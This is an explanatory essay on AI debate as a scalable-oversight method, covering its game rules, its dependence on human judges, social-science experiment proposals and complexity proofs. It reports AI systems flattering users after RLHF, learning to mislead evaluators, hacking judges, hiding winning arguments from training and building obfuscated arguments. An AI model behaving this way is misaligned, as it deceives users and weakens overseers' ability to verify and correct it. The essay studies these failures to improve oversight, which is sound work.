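# Why AI debate's safety guarantee rests on empirical facts about human judges

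## How AI debate is meant to work

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Researchers call methods for supervising AI systems on such tasks scalable oversight. In a debate, two AI systems argue for answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, introduced the idea.

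### Why approval is a poor target

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The truth of an answer affects this training only so far as it affects what people prefer.

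If those preferences are consistently biased away from the truth, training can make the bias worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which this happens for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Under light training, agreement with the user becomes more common if, among the answers the model would have given to a prompt before training, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. Heavier training gives more weight to extreme rewards, so a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even when correcting answers earn more on average.

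OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this happening in a product. An update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company had changed several things at once, so it could only say that the ratings had probably contributed.

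The experimental evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead is weaker than it first looked. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check each answer. After RLHF, these people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points in one reading-comprehension test, while the model's accuracy barely changed. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories so short that some 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, so the model could learn little except how to sound right. When they repaired one version of the experiment, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent with no sign of the original problem, though they did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They still accept that optimising for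 human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Human approval is a tolerable target as long as people can recognise good work. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gives the example of gymnastics: he is bad at it, but he can tell when somebody else has done a graceful flip. Other answers look fine but contain a flaw that a person would notice only if somebody pointed it out. A second system could do that, but the flaw it alleges may be bogus in a way the person cannot see, and then somebody has to point that out, and so on. Debate sets two systems against each other to continue this chain of criticism until they reach something the person can check.

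### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei define the simplest version in five steps, with two AI systems called Alice and Bob:

1. Alice and Bob both receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
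5. Each system's aim is to maximise its own chance of winning.

The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Alice and Bob therefore gain nothing by fooling the judge together, and Bob benefits from exposing any false claim Alice makes, provided the judge believes him. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both are honest, but rejected the idea for two reasons. Nobody has a definition of honesty to score with, and two systems that could both win might settle on a shared story that sounds consistent but is false.

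Training works by self-play. Alice and Bob can be two copies of one neural network, which debates itself repeatedly while the learning algorithm strengthens whatever led to wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go this way. The opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so the task gets harder as the system gets better. Human judges could not read that many debates, so the plan is to train another model to predict their verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer without any debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes one attempt to train language models through self-play debate.

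Both systems are free to defend the true answer, and the hope is that they will. In experiments, however, researchers usually assign the true answer to one side, called the honest debater, and a false answer to the other, the dishonest debater. They then count how often each wins.

Self-play is supposed to end up near an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Suppose Alice often invents statistics and Bob never challenges them. This isn't an equilibrium if Bob could win more often by challenging them. Once he does, Alice may do better by no longer inventing them. Training keeps finding improvements like these, and at an equilibrium none are left. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees self-play will reach one. They describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest and then lose the ability to catch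 lies because there are none to catch. One system can then win by lying again.

### One argument out of many

A debate has to be short enough for a person to read, but the considerations that bear on a question may be endless. Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on vacation to explain why a short debate might be enough. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now leans towards Alaska. Bob points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. In the version in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), Alice has no answer to this, and Bali wins.

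The judge's opinion flipped twice, and the judge might have felt sure at either point. The debate therefore stops when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

Alice could also have raised jet lag or the price of the flight, but the judge heard about neither. Or she could have said that Bali is too hot. Bob would have answered that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice would have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob would have pointed out that it is January. All these possible exchanges form a tree, which branches wherever a debater could have said something else, and the judge hears only one path through it. But a strong debater can foresee how each path would go, and Alice, who wants to win, chose the passport because it was her best chance. If her best objection fails, the others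 would presumably have failed too. A game of Go between two professionals provides similar evidence. An amateur who could not evaluate a single move can still count the score at the end and form a view about who is the better player.

We can work out who wins under best play by starting with the verdict the judge would give on each complete debate in the tree and working backwards. On her own turn, Alice has a winning position if at least one of her possible statements leads to another winning position for her, while on Bob's turn she has one only if all of his possible statements do. Two perfect debaters would reach the resulting outcome along a single path through the tree. Irving and colleagues used this structure to prove that, with an idealised judge, debate could settle a very large class of problems known as PSPACE.

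How reliable the inference from path to tree is depends on how good the debaters are. If Alice never thought of jet lag, the failure of her passport objection is little evidence that a jet lag objection would fail too. The inference also depends on the judge following some slightly odd rules. A debater who changes her answer halfway ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") must lose, even if Hawaii is a fine idea, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. And refuting one of the opponent's points is supposed to be enough to win, however many others there are. Irving and colleagues worried that people would find this rule unintuitive. A judge who has seen Alice refute Bob's weaker point may still believe his more moving one.

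Debate is also limited by its judge, however skilled the debaters are, because the judge gives the verdict at the end of each branch. A well-played debate is therefore evidence of what the judge *would* conclude from the entire tree, but that conclusion may be false. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out two separate claims that have to be shown. The first is that debate reproduces the result of the full tree, which would take far too many resources to run. The second is that the full tree, with verdicts from humans (or a model imitating them) on every path, gives mostly true results.

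### The central claim and the judge

Irving and colleagues base the usefulness of debate on their central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details and counterarguments that the other missed. They offer some evidence but no general proof, and write that "Whether this claim is true for any particular setting is empirical".

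The central claim is empirical because a refutation counts only if the judge accepts it. In the story about invented statistics, Alice stopped inventing them because Bob won debates by challenging them. If the judge found confident numbers impressive and challenges to them petty, Bob would learn to stop challenging and start inventing his own. The claim therefore depends on the judge assumption, which is that human judges reward truthful, checkable arguments over persuasive falsehoods when both sides argue as well as they can. The last condition matters because a judge may see through clumsy lies and still fall for the best ones, and training will search for those if they win debates.

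The toy model in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows most clearly how completely the outcome can depend on the judge. Debaters who know which of two possible answers to a question is true commit to their answers one after the other. If the answers differ, each side presents evidence for several rounds. Each piece of evidence for the false answer raises the judge's belief in that answer by 1 on a logarithmic scale, and each piece for the true answer raises belief in it by 1 + λ. So λ measures how much easier the truth is to argue to this judge, and it can be negative.

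If λ is slightly above zero, a long enough debate lets this small edge outweigh whatever the judge believed at the start. If the first debater picks the false answer, the second picks the true one and wins. If the first picks the true answer, the second would lose by opposing it and does better to agree, which gives each an even chance of being selected. Both therefore tell the truth. If λ is slightly below zero, the same reasoning leads both debaters to give the false answer. Because they agree, no debate takes place and the judge never hears the case for the truth. With two debaters, the judge's leaning outweighs any mild preference the debaters have about whether the judge is right. Sornwanee proves the first result even for debaters who mildly prefer that the judge be wrong, and the second even for debaters who mildly prefer that the judge be right.

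The model leaves out most of what people hope debate will do. Evidence in it only accumulates, and no statement ever refutes another. The model shows that competition alone does not favor the truth, but it does not establish whether λ is positive for real people on real questions.

Others recognized this weak point the same year debate was proposed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Researchers now call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI model as the judge, the researchers expect judge hacking to be the default result of debate training unless the designers restrict what the debaters can do.

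### What the guarantee would cover

Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, call debate's safety guarantee an asymptotic guarantee, meaning an argument that a system which does well enough in training must be approximately aligned. This is narrower than a promise that a given AI system will behave well, because it concerns what training rewards and holds only under certain conditions. A developer who wanted to rely on it would have to show that training had come close to an equilibrium, that near an equilibrium the system answers wrongly in at most a small fraction of cases, that continued training keeps this fraction small once the system is in use, and that the setting can tolerate that many errors.

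Each of these can fail separately. A system might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule this out. The assumption about judges enters at the second step. They argue that judges' random mistakes should average out over many debates, so they worry instead about systematic error, where a judge makes the same mistake every time they see a certain kind of claim. They would look for evidence of this in trial debates with people, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure. In 2025, they thought nobody could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

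Such trials need questions with known correct answers. They usually rely on an information gap, in which the debaters see material that the judge cannot, so that "knows more" takes the place of "thinks better", as Irving and colleagues put it. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to persuade the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval and had the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

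## The 2019 argument for experiments on human judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who also worked at OpenAI, argued for testing debate on people before anyone relies on it. They were writing about every method that trains AI on human answers, and used debate as their example. When OpenAI announced the paper in February 2019, it also advertised for social scientists to work on the problem full time.

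### The argument step by step

Irving and Askell do not number their steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training rewards the debaters for winning and for nothing else.
2. It therefore favours whatever the judge rewards.
3. Whether the judge rewards the truth depends on the judge.
4. Theory cannot settle what judges will do, because it takes the judge as given.
5. Machine learning cannot settle it either, because on these questions it has no standard of truth apart from the judge's verdicts.
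6. So somebody has to test people.
7. Testing people takes skills that most AI safety researchers lack and many social scientists have.

In the theoretical game, debaters aim only to win, but a company would probably not train a system on debate alone. Beth Barnes, who ran debate trials with human players at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a developer could start with a language model that already knows a lot and then train it to debate. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he thinks the leading companies plan to combine scalable oversight with monitoring and training of the model's character. A debater may therefore already have some honesty from other training. That honesty does not solve the problem if the judge rewards lies, because debate training then weakens it each time a lie wins.

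Which arguments win also depends on the opponent. Irving gives the example of a Go program that trains against one weak opponent, learns tricks that beat it, and then loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, Alice's invented statistics would keep winning if Bob never challenged them, even with a judge who would have penalized them had he done so. So training teaches debaters to argue in the way the judge rewards only if both debaters are good, which self-play is meant to ensure.

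A judge's performance is hard to separate from the rules of the debate. Barnes thought that people had hardly tried to design debates for truthfulness, so the dismal state of political debate was weaker evidence against debate than it looks. Barnes suggested several rules that might help, such as forbidding certain kinds of rhetoric or appointing monitors to look out for anything suspicious. With AI debaters, the judge could also question a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate. The copy would have no access to what was said later, so it could not adjust its story to fit. But someone still has to notice that the copy's answer conflicts with the later one, or that a piece of rhetoric breaks the rules. Experiments therefore need to test judges under particular rules and on particular kinds of question.

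Theory does not establish how human judges behave. The PSPACE result assumes an idealised judge, and Sornwanee's model works for either sign of λ. Barnes imagined a theorem that would allow for mistakes by starting from the rate at which judges err and the rate at which a dishonest debater finds openings, but someone would still have to measure those rates.

The claim about machine learning applies only to some questions. For others, the answer can be checked without relying on anyone's verdict. A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run code to see if it passes its tests. Developers don't need debate for these questions, and Irving and Askell write that if they had another source of truth, they would train on it directly. Debate is for the remaining questions, such as whether a policy is wise or whether a piece of safety research supports its conclusion. *Automated alignment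 is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness in research tasks of this kind. It also doubts that debate would solve the problem, because debate has no good way of combining pieces of evidence that are not independent.

A system that learns from people's answers to such questions may mislead them without intending to. Irving and Askell write that it might have no notion of truth separate from what people say is best.

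The argument for testing people is therefore sound, at least for questions that nobody can check by other means. But experimenters need questions with known answers, so every test uses somewhat the wrong questions, and somebody has to argue that the results carry over to the uncheckable ones. Irving and Askell propose starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, then working up to harder and more value-laden ones.

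### People in the debaters' place

In a "Wizard of Oz" study, researchers in human-computer interaction have a hidden person play the part of a machine that does not exist yet. Irving and Askell adapt this method to debate, without the secrecy. Two people take the place of the AI debaters, and a third person judges. The experiment involves no machine learning, so a psychologist with no background in AI could run it.

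In 2019, AI safety experiments mostly used video games and other simple tasks, but the problems with human judgement might appear only when people discuss difficult questions in ordinary language. AI systems could not yet hold such discussions, so the proposed experiments used human debaters instead.

Each experiment would try to answer one question: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?"

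The word "winning" is there because an average over ordinary debaters can mislead. If a hundred volunteers argue for randomly assigned answers and the honest side wins 80 per cent of the debates, the judges may be good at recognising the truth, or the volunteers may be poor liars. If one volunteer has found a trick that wins most debates for the false answer, it will barely change the average. But the trick matters more than the average, because AI debaters trained to win will find it and use it in every debate where it works.

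Irving and Askell would therefore train the debaters first, let them practise against each other, keep the ones who win most, and then measure how well the judges do. This makes experiments slow and expensive. A new kind of question may require new debaters or more practice for the old ones. Even then, there may be a better dishonest strategy that these debaters did not think of.

Barnes ran her trials in this spirit. She had people play the game strategically, and when players found a way around the rules, she changed the rules to favour honesty. When the interviewer asked how she would know that a set of rules was safe for powerful AI systems, she said she did not expect strong assurance. She hoped for reasons why a rule blocks a whole class of strategies, which would be a bit better than knowing that some people had tried to break the rules and failed.

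Nobody can save a copy of a human debater and question it later, as is possible with an AI debater, so an all-human experiment can only approximate a debate rule that relies on such copies.

### Choosing questions to debate

Irving and Askell give nine criteria for a good experimental task, which cover the question, the people, and what we can learn from the study as a whole.

| Concerns | Criterion | Reason |
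|---|---|---|
| The question | The experimenters know the true answer | Otherwise they cannot tell whether the right side won |
| The question | A false answer is plausible | Otherwise the honest debater wins however poor the judge is |
| The question | A conclusive argument is too long for the debate | Otherwise one side can write out a proof and ignore the other |
| The question | The judge can check some facts | If only the debaters saw a coin land, the judge has nothing to go on |
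| The people | The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise it is enough to ask the judge directly |
| The people | Liars have no "tells" | Tone of voice, eye contact or hesitation can expose a person but probably not an AI system |
| The study | There are enough questions, judges and debaters | The researchers will want to compare many versions of debate |
| The study | The task involves a known bias (optional) | The result then shows whether debate weakens the bias or strengthens it |
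| The study | The task is realistic (ideally) | People will want to use debate for science, ethics and the like |

Several of these criteria are hard to meet together, because questions with known answers tend to be too easy and those with plausible false answers tend to be too hard.

Expert debaters know more than the judge, but they are scarce and expensive, which limits how much data experiments can collect. They may also be bad at debating. Outside fields such as law, politics and philosophy, few experts have practice in building a coherent but misleading story, so they may be skilled only at telling the truth. Askell said in a 2018 talk that experiments should include questions that depend on probabilities, because real questions often do, but that people find arguments about probability hard to judge.

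It is difficult to test for bias using questions with known answers, because people tend to disagree on the subjects where bias matters most. Irving and Askell draw a possible way around this from a study in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name alone changed how often employers replied. Researchers could have people debate whether an employer should call back a similar applicant. Nobody knows whom the employer should hire, but most people would agree that the name should not affect the decision, and that is enough to test whether debate reduces the discrimination.

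Choices between gambles have the opposite problem. Psychologists have studied them for decades and know which mistakes people make, but a short calculation may settle which gamble is better and leave the dishonest debater with no argument to make.

Artificial tasks satisfy more of the criteria. In an early prototype at OpenAI, two people argued over whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. The task had an endless supply of questions, but it was unrealistic, and a judge could expose the liar by demanding a lot of details quickly. Irving and Askell conclude that researchers will need many experiments with different weaknesses. They admit that this takes longer and could miss problems that arise only when several difficulties occur together.

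### Superjudges

Irving and Askell's research programme consists of seven questions about judges. How well do untrained people judge debates? Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without knowing the right answers? Do people who judge well in one field also judge well in another? Does training help? Which kinds of question do people judge well? Which restrictions on the debaters make judging easier? Do groups judge better than individuals?

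Irving and Askell think emotional debates could turn out to be easier to judge than calm, factual ones, even though calm debates sound easier. Taking a majority vote among judges can improve accuracy or reduce it. Under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, a large group of independent voters will almost certainly reach the right verdict if each is right slightly more than half the time, and the wrong verdict if each is right slightly less than half the time.

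Irving and Askell model this work on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers to predict world events. For years, some amateurs, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better than their peers and many professionals. Their success came partly from methods that others could learn, and they did better still in teams. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' predictions even a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges" in a similar way.

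The comparison is encouraging about training, but judging AI debates is harder than forecasting. First, events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but nothing shows whether a verdict was right when nobody can check the answer. Second, AI debaters adapt to their judge, whereas world events don't adapt to the forecaster. Training strengthens whatever persuades the judge, so debaters might learn to exploit a single weakness in someone who judges ordinary arguments very well. Irving and Askell suspected that debate corrects people's errors above some threshold of judging ability and magnifies them below it.

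An audience member at Askell's talk asked who would evaluate the judges. Askell answered that researchers should evaluate them before training starts, on questions with verifiable answers. Another audience member worried that the public would supply millions of poor or malicious judgements. Askell replied that the judgements would come from a vetted pool of people, many of them with special training.

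Irving and Askell could not rule out needing a pool of tens of thousands of judges and tens of millions of short interactions. The plan may not work if only a few percent of people can judge well and the rest can't be taught. Askell accepted a trade-off between the quantity of data and the quality of judges, because more data from biased judges may not help.

### False positives

Irving and Askell are hopeful partly because they are trying to build something, whereas social scientists usually want to know how people behave in everyday life and have to take them as they are. A developer who needs good judges can train them and drop those who do badly, as long as this does not bias the remaining group. Developers can also give up on the kinds of question that people judge badly and train the AI system not to claim that it can answer them.

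They also expect comparisons between debate formats to hold up better than absolute results. An experiment might suggest that one format leads judges to the truth, and this might stop being true once the debaters become much more capable. The finding that this format works better than another is more likely to hold. That is plausible, but a ranking can change too, because a format that allows long arguments may help honest people explain themselves and also give a far more capable system more room to hide a flaw. A developer also could not know from a correct ranking whether the best format is good enough to use.

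They worry most about false positives, experiments in which debate appears to work when it does not. All-human debates are prone to this because people may be reluctant or unpractised liars, which handicaps only the dishonest side. An AI system might not have this handicap. If human debaters find a way to win by lying, a more capable AI system can presumably find it too, and it might find one even when they don't.

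Evidence from these experiments that debate fails with human players is therefore more trustworthy than evidence that it works. Irving and Askell would welcome evidence of failure because researchers could turn to other methods early and governments would have more time to slow down dangerous development.

### Now that AI systems can debate

One reason for using human debaters no longer applies. Askell explained in 2018 that people were playing the debaters because the necessary language models did not exist yet. They do now, and researchers have had human judges evaluate debates between them. Unlike human debaters, AI debaters have no tone of voice or eye contact to give them away, and they can argue thousands of debates without losing patience. They may still argue weakly for false answers if their developers have trained them to be honest.

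Better AI debaters make the question about the judge more pressing, though, because an AI system that argues well can search for the judge's weaknesses more thoroughly than a human volunteer can.

There are still reasons to use human debaters as well. Irving said on 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that when AI models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays and the exchange breaks down after a few turns. People can argue for hours and make dozens of points. Human players also discovered the obfuscated argument, which is probably debate's most serious known problem. It is a long false argument whose error neither debater can locate. Irving recalled that it turned up in Barnes's experiments before anybody described it in theory.

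Irving and Askell wanted to know how people judge systems far more capable than any that existed in 2019. Today's models are closer to those systems than human volunteers are, but they are still substitutes. If a model lies in an experiment and loses, the result doesn't show whether a better liar would have won, and experiments with human debaters have the same limitation.

### Whose expertise

The last step of the argument is the easiest to dispute, because even if somebody has to run experiments on people, it doesn't follow that social scientists have to. Machine-learning researchers have already run many of them. Barnes came to OpenAI from DeepMind, where she had been research assistant to the chief scientist. Julian Michael's group at New York University ran the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and the outside skill it brought in was arguing. He recalls in the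 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of the university's debate team.

Experiments with people can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to human behavior. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that a piece of code in Wen and colleagues' study had cut the stories short, a flaw that a psychologist would have been no more likely to catch than anyone else.

Irving and Askell claim only that a background in machine learning is not sufficient. This is more convincing for experiments meant to show that honesty wins than for those looking for a winning dishonest strategy, which need clever players and the patience to watch them. To conclude that honesty wins, researchers have to rule out tells, badly motivated liars, unrepresentative judges and lucky samples, and experimental psychologists have long experience with problems like these. Specialists are therefore probably most needed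 where a false positive would do the most harm. Askell also indicated that training in the humanities was not enough, telling her audience that philosophy was less useful for running social science experiments than they might think.

It is also unclear how many social scientists the field needs. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (2022), the computational cognitive scientist Vael Gates reads the 2019 call as a search for a few people with PhD-level training in quantitative cognitive science who have run many experiments on people, can program and can work alongside machine-learning researchers. Gates estimates that such jobs come up at most twice a year. An applicant for such a job at DeepMind told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on people.

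This is narrower than what Irving and Askell wrote. They included experimental psychology, economics, political science and law among the relevant fields, and expected the work to require many researchers. But Gates was describing the job market, and acknowledged the objection that the number of vacancies may be a poor measure of how much work needs doing, because companies may not be paying for it.

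The argument for a larger role returned in 2026. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that developers depend on human judgement at every stage, from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system and overseeing its work, and that researchers have hardly studied what these judgements are like. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

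- People's judgements are biased and change with the context.
- People hold different values and dispute them.
- They have limited attention and can only get through so much work.
- They have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise.
- They cannot reliably verify work that lies beyond their expertise.

Debate is mainly an attempt to get around the last of these, and the assumption about judges is most vulnerable to the first. Disputed values are a separate problem. Irving and Askell mostly set it aside in 2019 by considering how to align a system with one person, which they thought was hard enough. The list is good evidence that developers need to know more about the people they rely on, but it does not settle how many of the researchers should be social scientists. It is also not an independent endorsement of the 2019 argument, because Irving helped write it.

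Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, a somewhat different group without Irving, appealed to cognitive scientists in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting. They write that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how companies develop the most advanced AI systems. They also ask what human feedback measures. Psychologists know, for instance, that adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and that people often stop searching once they have found something good enough. Researchers have rarely applied these findings to the open-ended written answers that AI developers ask people to compare.

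The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Voudouris works, lists experiments in a research agenda called *Cognitive Science*. The agenda credits Irving and Askell with inspiring many of its questions and makes several of theirs more specific. Where Irving and Askell asked whether groups judge better than individuals, AISI asks whether it helps to give more weight to confident judges, or to let judges talk before deciding. It also asks whether people ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it uncritically. AISI assumes that non-experts can judge how far to trust a human expert from surface features such as tone and crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models.

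AISI still wants people to play the debaters in experiments that are beyond current language models. One of its proposals is to use human participants to test a newer version of debate that so far has been studied through proofs but not experiments. AISI treats the whole problem as mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing the rules of a game so that its players produce a good outcome. Working on this requires knowledge of incentives and machine learning as well as people, which is close to the job Gates described.

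## What the mathematical proofs show and what they assume about the judge

In their PSPACE proof, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, which makes it possible to work out exactly how much the debaters add to what the judge could do alone. Later proofs include human judgement, but mostly treat its answers as correct by definition.

### A program in the judge's place

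The program, called H, reads the question and whatever statements the debaters have made, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. H has to run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters can compute as much as they like.

What H can settle depends on how many statements it reads first:

| Statements | Formula | Class of problems |
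|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x₀ H(q, x₀) | NP |
| Two | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁) | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | Level n of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Polynomially many | The same, with more statements for longer questions | PSPACE |

For a debate of three statements, the full formula is ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂) = 1, where:

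- q is a yes-or-no question. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no.
- x₀ and x₂ are Alice's statements, and x₁ is Bob's reply.
- ∃x₀ means "there is a statement x₀ such that".
- ∀x₁ means "for every statement x₁".
- H(…) = 1 means that the program decides for Alice after reading everything.

The formula is true if Alice has an opening move that leaves her a winning answer to every possible reply. The same rule applied to the tree of arguments about Alaska and Bali.

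Without any statements, H must find the answer by itself. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which people show a system the right answers. With one statement, H only has to check an answer that Alice supplies, much as checking a completed giant sudoku is easy even though filling it in may be very hard. They compare this case to reinforcement learning, in which people score what the system produces. Each further statement takes debate one level up the polynomial hierarchy.

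If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

The proof relies on a textbook theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of this kind with a fast H. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true.

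### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the question of how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. If the limit is 16, the answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims seven. She must divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two counts don't add up to seven, the judge notices and she loses. If they do, at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to divide the count for that half in the same way.

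| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9 to 12, 1 in 13 to 16 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9 to 10, 1 in 11 to 12 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 for the number 9, 0 for the number 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | Nothing left to divide |

H now has to check whether 9 is prime. It isn't, so Alice loses. However she divided her false total, at least one count would have been false. If she had said six and divided it truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to point to, so her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

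Narrowing 16 numbers to one took four halvings. Narrowing a billion takes 30, so H does 30 additions and tests one number. Debaters can check a long simulation the same way, but only if it involves no chance. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step.

Bob's job is harder because he needs the true count for each half to know which one is false. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the limit, or about 10⁵⁰ steps for a 100-digit limit. The theorem allows this because it puts no bound on the debaters' computing power.

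### What the theorem assumes about H

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge H, fitted to that problem, so that perfect play solves it. For counting primes, we choose a program that can add and recognise a prime. For Go, we choose one that can apply the rules and count the score. H is right by stipulation, because the formula that contains H defines the correct answer. If we swapped in a program that classified 9 as prime, the game would still have a winner under perfect play, namely Alice.

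Nobody can choose people to fit a problem in this way. A person can add two numbers, but nobody has shown which simple checks would together establish that a policy is wise, or that people would carry them out correctly. The theorem is good evidence that two competing debaters can greatly extend what a reliable judge can decide, but it is no evidence that people are reliable judges. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only". They infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits what debate can do, and they leave open whether people are above it.

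The theorem also assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will decide. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. In their model, the debaters start out knowing nothing about the judge and learn only from verdicts. In some cases, opposing debaters can never learn to give the right answers, while cooperating debaters can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. A few wrong verdicts can also cause many errors in what the debaters learn.

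### Human judgement as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaces debaters that have unlimited computing power with ones that run in polynomial time, and reintroduces human judgement into the mathematical model.

Computer scientists already knew how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful, untrusted machine, but their methods need an exact definition of the task, such as the code of a program. Human judgement has no code that anyone can read, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues model it as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The main classical theorems are false for computations that consult an oracle, but the checker can still verify them efficiently if two machines compete to convince it.

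Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to determine whether caffeine helps students learn by finding the relevant studies, leaving out those with clear methodological flaws, and analysing the rest. The oracle decides whether a study has a clear flaw. In the simplest version of the protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step he disputes, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater with limited computing power can win this debate even against a dishonest one with unlimited power. The number of questions for the human judge stays the same however long the work is. After training, the debate runs without a human judge, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

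People disagree about what counts as a flaw, so a second version lets the oracle answer yes with some probability. Alice might state that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters. This version works well only if the final answer isn't too sensitive to people's answers. If shifting the probabilities of those answers by one percentage point moves the probability of the final answer by at most K points, the number of ratings needed is proportional to K². That number doesn't grow with the length of the work, but with the constants in the published protocol, it runs into the millions even when K is 1.

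Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote out this proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so any doubts should concern the assumptions. One is that Alice can produce a complete written argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. Another is that the debaters can predict people's answers very accurately.

The proofs assume that the human oracle cannot be wrong. They define the correct answer as whatever the instructions yield when people answer every question of judgement in them. If reviewers consistently overlook a certain statistical mistake, a review full of that mistake counts as correct. Making the oracle probabilistic doesn't change this, because the probabilities describe how people answer, not whether they are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the real oracle to be flawed, and they leave open what happens when it answers some questions wrongly.

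### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

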